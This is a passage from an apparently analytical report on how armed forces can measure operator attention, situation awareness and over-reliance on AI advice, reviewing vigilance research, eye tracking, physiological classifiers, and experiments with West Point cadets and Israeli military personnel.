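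Getting the unaided answer is also difficult. Most of the experiments in the review asked people to decide first and then showed them the AI's advice. An analyst studying satellite images could work that way, but an air-defence crew with seconds to act could not. Committing to an answer first may also make people think harder than they normally would, and their scores would then overstate how well they perform in everyday work.

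The alternative is to give the same cases to a separate group without AI. *Beyond AI advice* used such a comparison to infer how often people had accepted advice. This avoids interrupting the operator, but it only shows what people like her would do on average without AI, so it can't establish that she over-relied on the AI in a particular case.

Whichever method the force uses, it has to decide what counts as a better solution. Hunter and colleagues note that a quick, reasonably accurate answer is sometimes preferable to a slower, more accurate one. For example, a crew that could identify a missile perfectly, but only after impact, isn't over-reliant if it trusts a machine that is right 95% of the time.

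### Stated trust and confidence

Asking operators whether they trust the system would be much easier, but trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone can distrust a system and still have to use it, or trust it highly just because it tends to agree with them. They conclude that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

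Military testers can measure trust and performance side by side. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, by Brewer, Baker and colleagues, describes live-fire exercises in which crews worked with an armed uncrewed vehicle at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. The exercises produced gunnery scores, and the researchers used separate measures of team trust to study how the crews worked together.

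Confidence is a separate measure of how sure the operator is of her own decision. It is more useful when testers compare it with her results. If she says she is 90% sure of each of 100 decisions, about 90 of them should be right. If only 70 are, she is overconfident, and her commander should know that before acting on her certainty. But she could be perfectly calibrated and still have a low catch rate if she knows that she is often guessing.

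### What the surveys of metrics recommend

Several surveys list other things that a force could measure, and there is still no standard set. Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2018), in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, found no agreed benchmark metrics. Seven years later, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, were still calling for standard benchmarks. Their team, which included US Army researchers, compared twelve earlier surveys and judged that only two fully covered metrics and none fully covered the testbeds for trying them out. (They gave their own survey full marks in every category.)

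Much of the military advice is about teams. *Team Metrics*, a NATO meeting paper by van Miltenburg, Martin and colleagues on crews who control several drones together, calls for measures of teamwork, coordination and readiness across all the people and machines involved. This fits Wojton and colleagues' advice to score the team. Team measures also cover failures that individual catch rates would not explain, such as two operators each assuming that the other is watching a drone. Wojton and colleagues also want measures to be relevant to the mission, quantitative and, if possible, objective. Catch rates and false-rejection rates meet that standard when the ground truth is sound.

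It's less clear whether trust belongs among the measures. Wojton and colleagues include it in their list, but the National Academies found a growing number of rival methods for measuring trust in AI and said that researchers still had to establish their reliability and validity. Two questionnaires might therefore produce different trust scores for the same crew, and a tester would have no good way to choose between them.

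The National Academies are more confident about workload and situation awareness, which they say researchers have studied and validated extensively in work on automation. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (Hora de Carvalho, 2024) criticises a 2017 framework for telling testers to measure trust and situation awareness without specifying how. Both views could be right, because good methods may exist even if a checklist that only names "situation awareness" won't help a tester find them.

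Damacharla and colleagues describe most of their measures of people as well established. They treat stress as a sign of workload, and say researchers measure it through hormones in blood, saliva or urine, or through heartbeat patterns. Stress might be a good sign of workload in an office, but a soldier under fire could have high stress hormones with very little to do.

Researchers agree even less about where fatigue belongs. Wojton and colleagues group it with workload, as a limit on a person's available effort, while Damacharla and colleagues list it under physical health, with stamina and stress. Neither grouping shows that a tester can tell a tired operator from a busy one. For now, it makes more sense to score operators on what they accept and reject, and to use workload and fatigue measures to look for an explanation when those scores fall.

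## Measuring attention during a watch

A catch rate doesn't show whether an operator missed errors through inattention or poor judgement. An operator who catches 90% of errors in her first half-hour may catch far fewer in her third hour, so a force needs to measure attention more than once per watch.

### How attention changes over a watch

In the Second World War, British airmen flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for German submarines. They were well trained and had obvious reasons to concentrate, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why.

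Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and report its rare double steps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research for tank crews, detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Many later experiments found the same pattern, and at least half of the final loss usually came in the first 15 minutes.

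Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. According to Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a phone call, a half-hour break or telling people how well they were doing could reduce or remove it, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. So when a crew misses targets, its commander probably won't help by telling it to concentrate.

Watching a pointer is much simpler than supervising drones. In a later experiment that was closer to modern work, 26 men and 26 women each monitored a simulated air traffic display of 16 aircraft for two hours. Ten changes appeared every half-hour, and people took significantly longer to notice them as the session went on.

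More complicated displays don't have a consistent effect on the decline in performance. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes several experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. In another, people watched three displays and the decline began with the first signal. A force can't assume that its operators will follow Mackworth's curve. A steady score over a shift may only mean that an operator was inattentive from the start.

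Researchers have also disagreed since the 1960s about what the decline consists of. In some experiments, people became worse at telling signals from everything else (a fall in d′). In others, d′ stayed the same while people became more reluctant to report a signal (a rise in c). Klein and Feltmate discuss another possibility, that people stop attending altogether for part of the watch.

Suppose that when an operator is paying attention, she catches 80% of wrong outputs and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. She daydreams for a quarter of the watch and lets every output through while she does. Over the whole watch, she catches 60% of wrong outputs and wrongly rejects 7.5% of correct ones. Her performance while attending hasn't changed, but d′ calculated over the whole watch falls from 2.1 to 1.7 and c rises from 0.2 to 0.6, which makes her look less skilled and less willing to reject outputs.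 A break might help her, while training in recognising errors wouldn't help much, but her commander can't tell from the catch rate alone which she needs.

Tests can easily make people look more attentive than they would be on a real watch. People detect a larger share of signals when signals are frequent or regular, and those who practised with frequent signals keep doing better after signals become rare. People can also rest between signals that come at predictable times. An air-defence crew that does well in a simulator with a hostile drone every five minutes may do much worse on a night when one drone comes at 4 a.m. or none comes at all.

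### Questions about the situation

The most direct way to find out what an operator has taken in is to interrupt her and ask. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley introduced in 1988, does this in a simulator. The tester stops the simulation at a random moment, hides the displays and asks questions about what was happening. The score is the percentage of correct answers.

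The questions test all three parts of situation awareness. An operator supervising four drones might have to say which one is furthest north, why drone 3 has turned back and which one will run short of fuel first. Testers choose the questions by interviewing experienced operators about their goals, their decisions and the information each decision requires. The interviews take a lot of work, and testers have to repeat them for each new role.

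A single freeze gives only a rough score. If the operator answers 9 of 12 questions correctly, she scores 75%, but her true level could plausibly be from about 43% to 95%. The tester needs many freezes, or many operators, before concluding that one display is better than another.

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and the displays visible. A signal tells the operator that a question is waiting, and she accepts the question when she has a quiet moment. Her score depends on how quickly she gives the right answer. Unlike SAGAT, which relies on her memory, SPAM gives credit to an operator who doesn't remember a drone's altitude but knows exactly where to find it. That seems fairer for jobs in which the display is always available.

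Reasonably good evidence supports both methods. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) cites analyses pooling many studies, which found that SAGAT and SPAM were reliable and predicted performance about equally well. It also describes a 1995 experiment by Endsley in which operators of an automated system understood the situation less well under full automation than under partial automation or none. A force that tested only whether these operators kept the system running might not have noticed their poorer understanding until something went wrong.

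Interrupting people causes problems, though. SAGAT only works in simulations because a real air battle can't be frozen. SPAM doesn't require a freeze, but operators wait for a quiet moment to answer, so it measures them when they are least busy. Questions can also teach operators what to watch. An operator who is asked about fuel may well check it more often. And since Mackworth found that an interruption can restore attention, asking questions every few minutes may prevent the lapses the tester is looking for.

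Green and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses suggest running short simulated missions, each less than a day long, alongside a larger military test. Testers can stop these missions to question operators, and can mark the answers because they know the true situation throughout. The larger test stays realistic.

Having operators rate their own awareness after a mission is much easier. In the best-known questionnaire, the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), they rate how well they understood the situation, how much attention it required and how much attention they had available. SART scores predict performance only weakly, and a pooled analysis suggests that they don't predict scores on objective questions such as SAGAT's. Critics say SART largely measures workload. Another questionnaire, designed for infantry missions, did not predict mission performance.

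An operator who missed a drone usually doesn't know that she missed it, so she may report excellent awareness because nothing seemed to go wrong. Operators' ratings of their own awareness can still be useful for finding out which parts of a display confused them. Green and colleagues say that operational testers mostly use surveys to measure situation awareness, and they warn against relying on surveys when awareness is critical to a system.

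Ratings by an expert observer do not depend on the operator's memory or self-image. There is some evidence that one such scale, for infantry platoon leaders in urban combat, agrees with scores on objective questions and predicts performance. It may not transfer to console operators, because the observer has to infer awareness from behaviour, and an attentive operator may sit as still as one who is daydreaming.

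Green and colleagues also propose scoring the reports that soldiers already have to make. Before an operation, commanders list the information they most need, such as the position of enemy launchers. If a sensor operator has 50 known items to find, testers can measure how many she reports, how many of her reports are right and how long she takes. Testers wouldn't have to interrupt her, but the method is still untested. The scores would also reflect more than attention, since an operator might see a launcher but be too busy to report it.

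### Reaction times

A reaction-time test measures alertness without questions about the situation. In the psychomotor vigilance task, common in sleep research, a light comes on at random intervals of a few seconds, and the person presses a button as fast as possible each time. The task lasts five to ten minutes. Testers look at the average reaction time and the number of very slow responses.

A force could use this test before a watch to identify operators who are too tired to start. It would be less useful during the watch, because the operator has to look away from her displays to take it. A motivated person can also compensate for lost sleep for a while, so she might pass a ten-minute test and still drift off during the four quiet hours that follow.

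A secondary task runs alongside the main one. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which people watched Mackworth's clock while pressing a button whenever a light flashed. As the session went on, they detected fewer double steps and took longer to respond to the light. Both effects were much smaller in another group, which had a 30-second break every five minutes. On average, people were best at detecting double steps and avoiding false reports when they were responding quickly to the light. This is good evidence that reaction times can reveal lapses in attention to a different task, at least when both tasks are simple.

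A slow response is more difficult to interpret when the task is harder. An analyst who takes eight seconds to notice a light may be asleep, or she may be so absorbed in a suspicious vehicle that she has no attention to spare. The extra task can also change what the tester is trying to measure, either by taking attention from the main task or by making a dull watch less dull.

The force can avoid some of this by timing responses that the job already requires. Suppose an operator normally acknowledges 95% of routine messages within ten seconds, but in the third hour of one watch she takes longer than that for 6 out of 20. At her usual rate, she would be slow on about one of the 20, and the chance of six or more would be about 1 in 3,000. Something has almost certainly changed, but her commander would have to check what else was happening before concluding that it was her attention.

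Comparing how quickly an operator answers messages with her own usual times is fairer than setting one limit for everyone, because some people are faster than others. But answering a message only shows that she noticed it. To find out whether she would notice a mistake by the AI, the force has to see how she responds to real or planted mistakes.

### Where the operator looks

Eye trackers can record attention without requiring the operator to respond to anything. A typical one uses a camera below the screen to track where she is looking. Software divides the screen into areas and calculates how long she looked at each one, how soon she looked at something new when it appeared, and how long it has been since she last checked each area. A supervisor could use this to see, for example, that she hasn't looked at one of the four drones on her screen for twelve minutes.

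Attention scores are more useful if the force decides beforehand what the operator should look at. If two seconds are enough to read a drone's status, looking at it for 30 seconds is no better. One reasonable score is the share of important changes that the operator looked at in time to act. For example, if 20 tracks changed from "unknown" to "hostile" and she looked at 17 of them within ten seconds, she would score 85%.

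Green and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis that found eye tracking can assess situation awareness, but they say researchers need to do more work before making firm recommendations. Older vigilance research found that people generally do worse on visual tasks than on listening tasks. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that visual performance can rise to the level of listening when people are fixed so closely to the display that they can't look away. Looking away therefore seems to explain some of the misses in visual tasks, and an eye tracker would record it.

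People listening for signals also miss more of them as time passes, even though they don't need to face a sound to hear it. They miss signals because their minds wander. An operator's mind can also wander while her eyes stay on the screen, and an eye tracker would record her as looking at the right place.

Even an alert operator can look at something without noticing it. Green and colleagues mention that expert air traffic controllers may miss information that contradicts what they expect, such as an aircraft whose type doesn't match the one on their paperwork. A controller can look straight at the aircraft and see the type he expected. Experience makes this worse in some ways, because experts save time by not examining everything carefully.

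Eye tracking therefore gives much stronger evidence that an operator missed something than that they noticed it. If an airliner turned towards the coast and Ben never looked at its track, he almost certainly didn't know about the turn, unless someone told him over the radio. If Anna looked at the track for three seconds and accepted a wrong label, she may have missed the turn, or noticed it and trusted the machine anyway. To find out which, a tester would have to ask her what the aircraft was doing. Combining eye tracking with a few questions is more informative than using either alone, though the questions again interrupt the operator.

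A force should also be careful about rewarding operators for their eye-tracking scores. An operator who knows she must look at every drone once a minute can learn to sweep her eyes around the screen without thinking about any of the drones.

### Heart, brain and skin signals

A wristband can record an operator's pulse and sweating, and a headset can record changes in blood flow or electrical activity in her brain. A program called a classifier then uses these signals to label her state, for example as "attentive" or "inattentive". This method is appealing because it could work continuously, even when she has nothing to do.

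Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, describes a method for classifying an operator's mental workload by combining signals from the body with records of what the operator is doing. He used a surveillance simulator as a test case, and he wanted machines to detect when their operators were in difficulty and adapt to them. Combining the two kinds of data makes sense because a fast pulse could come from concentration, fear or climbing stairs, and the operator's actions may help identify the cause.

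However, an operator with a low workload may be watching closely or thinking about something else. A classifier that recognises low workload would therefore need further evidence before anyone used it to detect inattention.

Training a classifier requires labelled examples, which are hard to produce because nobody can see inattention directly. If the first ten minutes of a watch are labelled "attentive" and the second hour "inattentive", the classifier might learn to recognise anything that changes over two hours, such as a warmer room or a loose wristband. It would also be trained on wrong labels for any operator who stayed alert throughout.

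Another option is to use operators' own ratings as labels. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, describe earlier work that produced a preliminary model for classifying trust by combining people's ratings of their trust in a system with records of where they looked. A model trained this way learns to predict the ratings, so it will reproduce any errors in how people report their trust. Labels based on behaviour, such as whether the operator missed an event in the next minute, would be better for measuring attention.

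Individual calibration is necessary because a pulse of 80 might be high for one pilot and normal for another. Scielzo and Lin compared each pilot's heart rate with that pilot's average during the rest of the mission. That works for analysing data afterwards, but a live detector can't use the average of a mission that hasn't finished. It would need an earlier baseline, which may no longer be accurate if the pilot has since slept badly or drunk a lot of coffee.

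A force should test a classifier on people and days that weren't in its training data. If one operator's afternoon supplies both the training and test data, the classifier can score well by learning how her body behaved that afternoon. It might then fail on a new operator, or on the same operator a week later. A supplier that advertises 95% accuracy should say which kind of test produced the figure.

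Scielzo and Lin's F-16 simulator experiment shows that a signal can be far from a usable detector. During each mission, participants received messages telling them whether their decisions had been right. The researchers found a statistically significant difference between pilots' heart rates within 30 seconds of these messages and those at other times.

The difference was tiny, about 7% of a standard deviation. On the researchers' scale, the readings averaged −0.03 near the messages and −0.01 at other times, with a standard deviation of about 0.28. If the readings followed a bell curve, someone guessing which of two readings came from near a message would be right about 52% of the time. A large number of readings can make a difference this small statistically significant, but that wouldn't make it useful for judging one pilot at one moment. The messages also came after a pilot had attacked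 or dismissed a target, so the change may have had more to do with that than with trust. The researchers also didn't try to detect inattention.

The researchers also lost much of their data. The simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless wristbands, and mistakes in the procedure left them with usable heart data only for the pilots, half of the participants. They describe the link between heart rate and trust as preliminary, which seems right. Green and colleagues add that such equipment is often expensive, needs technical expertise and produces health data that the force has to protect. Operators also can't wear the sensors in every setting.

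### Why most alarms could be false

Even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms if operators are usually attentive. Suppose a detector checks an operator once a minute. It raises an alarm in 90% of the minutes when she is inattentive, which is its sensitivity (a different quantity from d′). It stays quiet in 90% of the minutes when she is attentive, which is its specificity. If she is inattentive 5% of the time, 1,000 minutes would look like this on average:

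| | Inattentive | Attentive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| **No alarm** | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms (about 32%) are correct. During an eight-hour watch, the detector would go off about 67 times, and about 46 of those alarms would be false.

The detector does provide useful information. Without it, the chance that the operator is inattentive in a given minute is 5%. That chance rises to 32% after an alarm and falls to about 0.6% when there is no alarm. But a supervisor who assumes that every alarm means the operator was inattentive will be wrong about two times out of three.

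Making the detector more sensitive would barely help. If it detected 99% of inattentive minutes instead of 90%, about 34% of its alarms would be correct. Raising its specificity from 90% to 99% would make about 83% of them correct, because false alarms come from the 950 minutes when the operator is attentive. Buyers should therefore first ask how often the detector goes off while the operator is attentive.

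The share of alarms that are right also depends on how often operators lose attention. If the same detector were used on a crew that was inattentive 30% of the time, about 79% of its alarms would be right, compared with about 8% for a crew that was inattentive 1% of the time. A supplier can therefore make a detector look impressive by testing it on exhausted volunteers, even if the force plans to use it on well-rested crews.

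One remedy is to wait for two alarms in a row. If lapses lasted at least two minutes and the detector's mistakes in one minute were unrelated to its mistakes in the next, this would raise the share of correct alarms to about 81% but lower the share of lapses caught from 90% to 81%. The mistakes are probably related, though, because an operator whose pulse is high from a fever will still have a high pulse a minute later.

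How much false alarms matter depends on what each alarm triggers. If each one calls a supervisor, he may soon start ignoring them. Analysts who defend computer networks already face a similar problem, since they have to investigate large numbers of alerts, most of them false, according to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*. But if an alarm only suggests that the operator take a 30-second break when another person can cover for her, a false one does little harm. It may even help, since short breaks were beneficial in the experiment with the flashing light. A detector that is far too inaccurate for deciding whom to discipline could therefore still be good enough for scheduling breaks.

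### Trust ratings during a mission

Some researchers ask operators to rate their trust in the AI during a mission, since a questionnaire afterwards can't show when their trust changed. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues tested a scale from 1 (no trust) to 5 (complete trust) in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (2023). The scale stayed on screen, so people could change their rating at any time, and a prompt flashed if they hadn't for 30 seconds.

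The 28 participants directed simulated drones that searched for tornado survivors in Houston and brought them supplies. Eleven had served in the military, and five had experience as drone pilots or sensor operators. Each person flew four 12-minute missions, two with four drones and two with eight. The software suggested routes, but some led through smoke or outside the search area.

Participants could comply by accepting a suggestion unread, verify it by looking at the route first, or reject it unread. They verified about 81% of the sets of suggestions. Of the rest, they rejected 96 and accepted 23. Participants who had given higher ratings were more likely to comply, which suggests the scale measured something real. But the ratings had no meaningful correlation with how well participants did on the mission.

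Participants also ignored the prompts too often, and researchers had to remind them aloud. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to measure attention, because an inattentive operator will probably stop rating her trust as well. The time she takes to answer the prompt may be more informative than her rating. The 12-minute missions were too short to show how ratings would change over a long watch.

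Scielzo and Lin used the same scale with 28 people in the F-16 simulator, half of them military pilots and half with little or no flying experience. Each participant directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences for up to 15 minutes at a time. The software estimated how likely each radar signal was to be a real target instead of a decoy, and participants could open the data from individual aircraft to check the estimate. The software was right throughout one mission, wrong throughout another, and switched between right and wrong partway through the other two.

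Average trust was 3.8 in missions that began with good advice and 2.4 in missions that began with bad advice. Changing the quality of the advice partway through made no significant difference to a mission's average rating. First impressions had a similar effect in the 2023 experiment, where people who initially received poor routes rejected more of the good ones later. If this happens in combat, a pilot who sees the software get the first few targets right may keep trusting it after it starts to fail. But the averages can't show how quickly any one pilot noticed the change.

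The trust ratings did not significantly predict how accurately participants identified targets or how often they followed the advice, although the paper's discussion says that higher trust went with better performance when the advice was good. Scores on a longer questionnaire after each mission did correlate with both (0.41 for accuracy and 0.48 for following advice). But by then participants had received reports on whether their decisions were right, so doing well may have raised their trust, rather than trust improving their performance. An independent test of the scale would help, because CAE USA, a military training company, funded the 2025 study and employed both people who wrote it, as well as most of those who wrote the 2023 study.

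The record of what people opened is probably a more useful measure of attention than the ratings. Software can log it without interrupting anyone, and an operator who approves a target without opening the evidence hasn't checked it. Verifying is part of the job for someone who is there to catch mistakes, though Hartzler and colleagues treat it as a sign of moderately low trust. They suspect that participants verified so often because they weren't very busy, so verification might be less common in a more demanding mission.

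An operator could open every recommendation without reading any, particularly if she knows that the force counts how many she opens. The participants in the drone experiment did more than open the suggested routes, because after looking at them they accepted significantly more of the good ones than the poor ones.

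## Testing judgement in simulations before deployment

An operator can look at the right evidence and still accept a wrong answer. To measure her judgement, testers need cases whose answers they already know. Simulations are the easiest way to get these cases before a system enters service.

### Building the test

In the usual design, the operator first answers a question herself, then sees the AI's advice and keeps or changes her answer. Horowitz and Kahn used this design in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

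Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They had a guide to three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right. Ten scored rounds followed, and a typical round went like this:

1. The participant saw a partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to call it friendly or enemy.
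2. A supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, gave its own identification.
3. The screen reminded the participant of the first answer and asked for a final one.

The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether it came from the AI or the analyst. They also described some advisers as having had "extensive testing and training" and others as still going through it. That makes eight combinations. In a ninth condition, participants learned that their team couldn't reach them, and their first answer stood.

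Testers should choose at random which advice is wrong. If the wrong advice came only with the aircraft that were hardest to see, testers couldn't tell whether the advice or the poor view caused operators' mistakes. Ideally, each aircraft appears with right advice for some operators and wrong advice for others.

A military force could adapt this method to its own work. Suppose analysts have to identify missile launchers among the vehicles in 40 satellite images, and later photographs have established the correct answers. Each analyst gives her own answer, reads the software's and then makes a final decision. One group gets a minute per image and another gets ten seconds. If the first group catches 85% of the software's errors and the second catches 60%, the commander learns that the faster pace raised the share of missed errors from 15% to 40%.

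In the original experiment, participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers, so it doesn't show how often people change their minds on a second look alone. If people switch in 8% of cases after wrong advice but would have switched in 5% anyway, the advice accounts for only 3 percentage points. A force using this design should therefore give some operators a second look with no advice.

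Testers should also show the advice first in some cases, particularly if the real system will display its recommendation immediately. An operator may defend an answer she has already given, or may never form her own if she sees the machine's first. These cases can't show what she would have answered alone, but comparing them with the cases where she answers first would show whether the order matters.

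In some cases, the operator has no way to check the advice. In the experiment's five harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden, and Kahn and colleagues excluded these rounds when counting the cadets' errors. A force may want to include such cases, since operators will meet them, but it should score them separately, because accepting a wrong label when the aircraft's tail is hidden is a different failure from accepting one when the tail is visible.

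### What makes people change their answers

In the nine-country study, participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They were more likely to switch in harder rounds and when the adviser was described as extensively tested.

People who had got all five practice aircraft wrong switched their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for people who had got all five right. This makes sense, since people who know they are bad at a task have more reason to take advice.

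Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, their experience of using it and how much they had heard about it into an index. The estimated chance of people switching their answer after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, 25% for those with a modest background and 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

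If the study's interpretation is right, a short introductory course on AI could make operators trust it more than they should. But the study compared people with different AI backgrounds and didn't follow anyone as they learned. Switching to the AI's answer also isn't always automation bias, because people who switch when the AI is right are using it properly. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that improved the answer was higher for those with more AI background, rising from about 50% to nearly 70%. This is better evidence that knowledge helps than the switching rate alone.

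The West Point cadets and civilians of the same age responded to different cues. The cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had supposedly finished its testing and in 4.6% when it hadn't. They switched about as often with an AI adviser (6.5%) as with a human one (6.1%). The civilians switched in 11% to 12% of rounds in all of these conditions. The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high for both groups, so the comparisons are probably more reliable than the rates themselves.

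Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, because a well-tested system usually deserves more confidence. In this experiment, however, the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the untested one, and the cadets still followed it nearly twice as often. Operators could respond just as strongly to a supplier's exaggerated claims about testing. A force could check for this by giving operators a system that performs badly, telling them it is well tested, and measuring how quickly they notice the poor performance.

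### How often the cadets followed wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues surveyed the cadets in May 2025. They emailed 529 students on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey in return for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university, looking at the easier rounds in which the adviser was an AI.

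| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of switching when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first and last percentages in each column differ because they have different denominators. The cadets' 3.9% is a share of all 516 trials, including those where the advice was right. The advice was wrong in about half the trials, or roughly 258, and the cadets followed it in 20 of those, which is 7.8%. The same calculation for the civilians gives 143 out of 796, or 18.0%.

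The 8.3% and 18.2% come from a statistical model that includes only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, trust in AI, AI background and practice scores. These figures are more useful because they show what happened when the machine made a mistake. They are not very precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians.

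The cadets caught an estimated 69% of the AI's errors, assuming they identified aircraft as well in the scored rounds as in practice, where they got 77% right. At that rate, their first answer was right in about 199 of the 258 trials with wrong advice. They switched in 20 of those, so they caught about 179 of the errors. The share of the 258 trials without a switch, about 92%, is higher than the catch rate because it includes trials in which the cadet's first answer was wrong and the AI agreed with it.

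The civilians got 52% of the practice aircraft right, about what they would have scored by guessing. By the same reasoning, they abandoned 143 of roughly 414 correct first answers (35%), compared with 10% for the cadets. This makes the gap between the groups look even wider, but people who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice, so many of the civilians may have behaved reasonably.

Kahn and colleagues adjust for practice scores in their model, and the difference between the groups remains. However, five practice aircraft are too few to measure skill precisely, so the cadets' greater skill may still explain part of the difference.

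### Did people reject right advice?

According to Kahn and colleagues, participants in both groups were far more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice. If so, a commander should worry more about operators ignoring the AI than obeying it.

The paper describes its analysis as covering advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals seem too large for that. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 trials with advice, whether or not the AI agreed with the cadet. The analysis includes 516. For the civilians, the expected total is 1,560 and the analysis includes 1,592. It therefore probably includes trials in which the AI and the participant agreed. A cadet who calls an aircraft friendly, sees that the AI agrees and keeps her answer hasn't rejected any advice.

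In that case, the advice was right in about 258 of the cadets' trials. A cadet can only reject right advice if her first answer was wrong, so 229 real rejections would mean that the cadets' first answers were wrong in at least 89% of these trials. They were right 77% of the time in practice. At that rate, right advice would have contradicted them about 59 times, so real rejections would be at most 11% of the 516 trials. Time pressure probably made them less accurate, but even if they had guessed, the maximum would be about 25%.

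So most of the 44.4% is probably agreement. This also undermines the finding that cadets and civilians were equally averse to algorithms, because the figure mixes rejections of the AI's advice with cases where people already agreed with it. It doesn't affect the finding about wrong advice, since anyone who switched to a wrong answer had disagreed with the AI at first.

Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that even when someone keeps a wrong answer after right advice, their experiment can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. Asking participants how sure they are before they see the advice would help. A cadet who was 95% sure and kept her answer may not distrust the AI, while one who was 55% sure and ignored a well-tested AI probably distrusts it.

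### Why the cadets did better

The experiment compared cadets with civilians and didn't test training, although Defense One (2026) reported it as reassuring news that cadets can be trained to be more appropriately sceptical of AI. The two groups differ in many ways. The cadets all attended West Point, an American academy that selects its students, and 72% of them were men, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43% were men. Kahn and colleagues think training is a likely explanation for the results, but say they can't prove it.

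The study's results provide some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, that lessons about AI made the difference. The cadets scored much higher on the AI background index (0.41 against 0.25), but in the statistical model a person's AI background did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice. The cadets' practice in making decisions under pressure, or greater effort, might have mattered more.

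Timing is another problem, because the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI probably hasn't changed much. The first point is convincing for identifying aircraft but less so for how people respond to AI advice, since by 2025 many people had seen a chatbot confidently state something false.

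The study weakens an argument for testing civilians in place of soldiers. In 2023, Horowitz and Kahn said there was no reason to assume the public would perform this task differently from the people who do it in real life. In 2026, they and other researchers found that cadets made less than half as many of these mistakes. Cadets aren't experienced operators either, and Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants, mid-career officers and other services.

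### Decisions to strike

Identifying an aircraft is very different from approving an attack. *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, came closer to testing that decision. For the study, Israeli researchers built a detailed replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments.

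The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes a plan to give participants intelligence about a target from either an AI or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to the AI because it seemed objective, or prefer human analysts because they doubted the AI and worried about who would be accountable for its errors.

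*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. This difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at Haifa who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, says they found no evidence of automation bias.

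A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study, said that the second experiment gave participants three pieces of source data for each strike. The reader also said that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If that is right, approval rates depend on more than the quality of the intelligence, and a force that compares operators' rates should take this into account.

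This study tested far more military personnel than the West Point experiment and used a more realistic system. But neither its abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay gives the size of the gap, and a gap of 2 percentage points would matter much less than one of 20.

The participants' hesitation also counts as algorithm aversion only if it was a mistake, and it may not have been. The published summaries include how willing people were to approve strikes, but not which strikes they should have approved. Suppose 70% of officers approve a strike when a human recommends it and 55% approve when an AI does. The officers advised by the AI were too cautious if the target is a real weapons store and the strike is lawful, but they did better than the other group if the building is a school.

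Comparing an AI with human analysts also can't rule out excessive trust in both. If officers approved 95% of the recommendations from each source, there would be no gap, but the officers might not be checking any of them. In the second experiment, the gap could disappear because people looked at the AI's evidence more carefully, or because the extra detail made its recommendations more persuasive. According to the abstract, which Schneier reproduces, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations. To confirm this for its own system, a force would need to include some wrong recommendations with convincing explanations and see whether operators still caught them.

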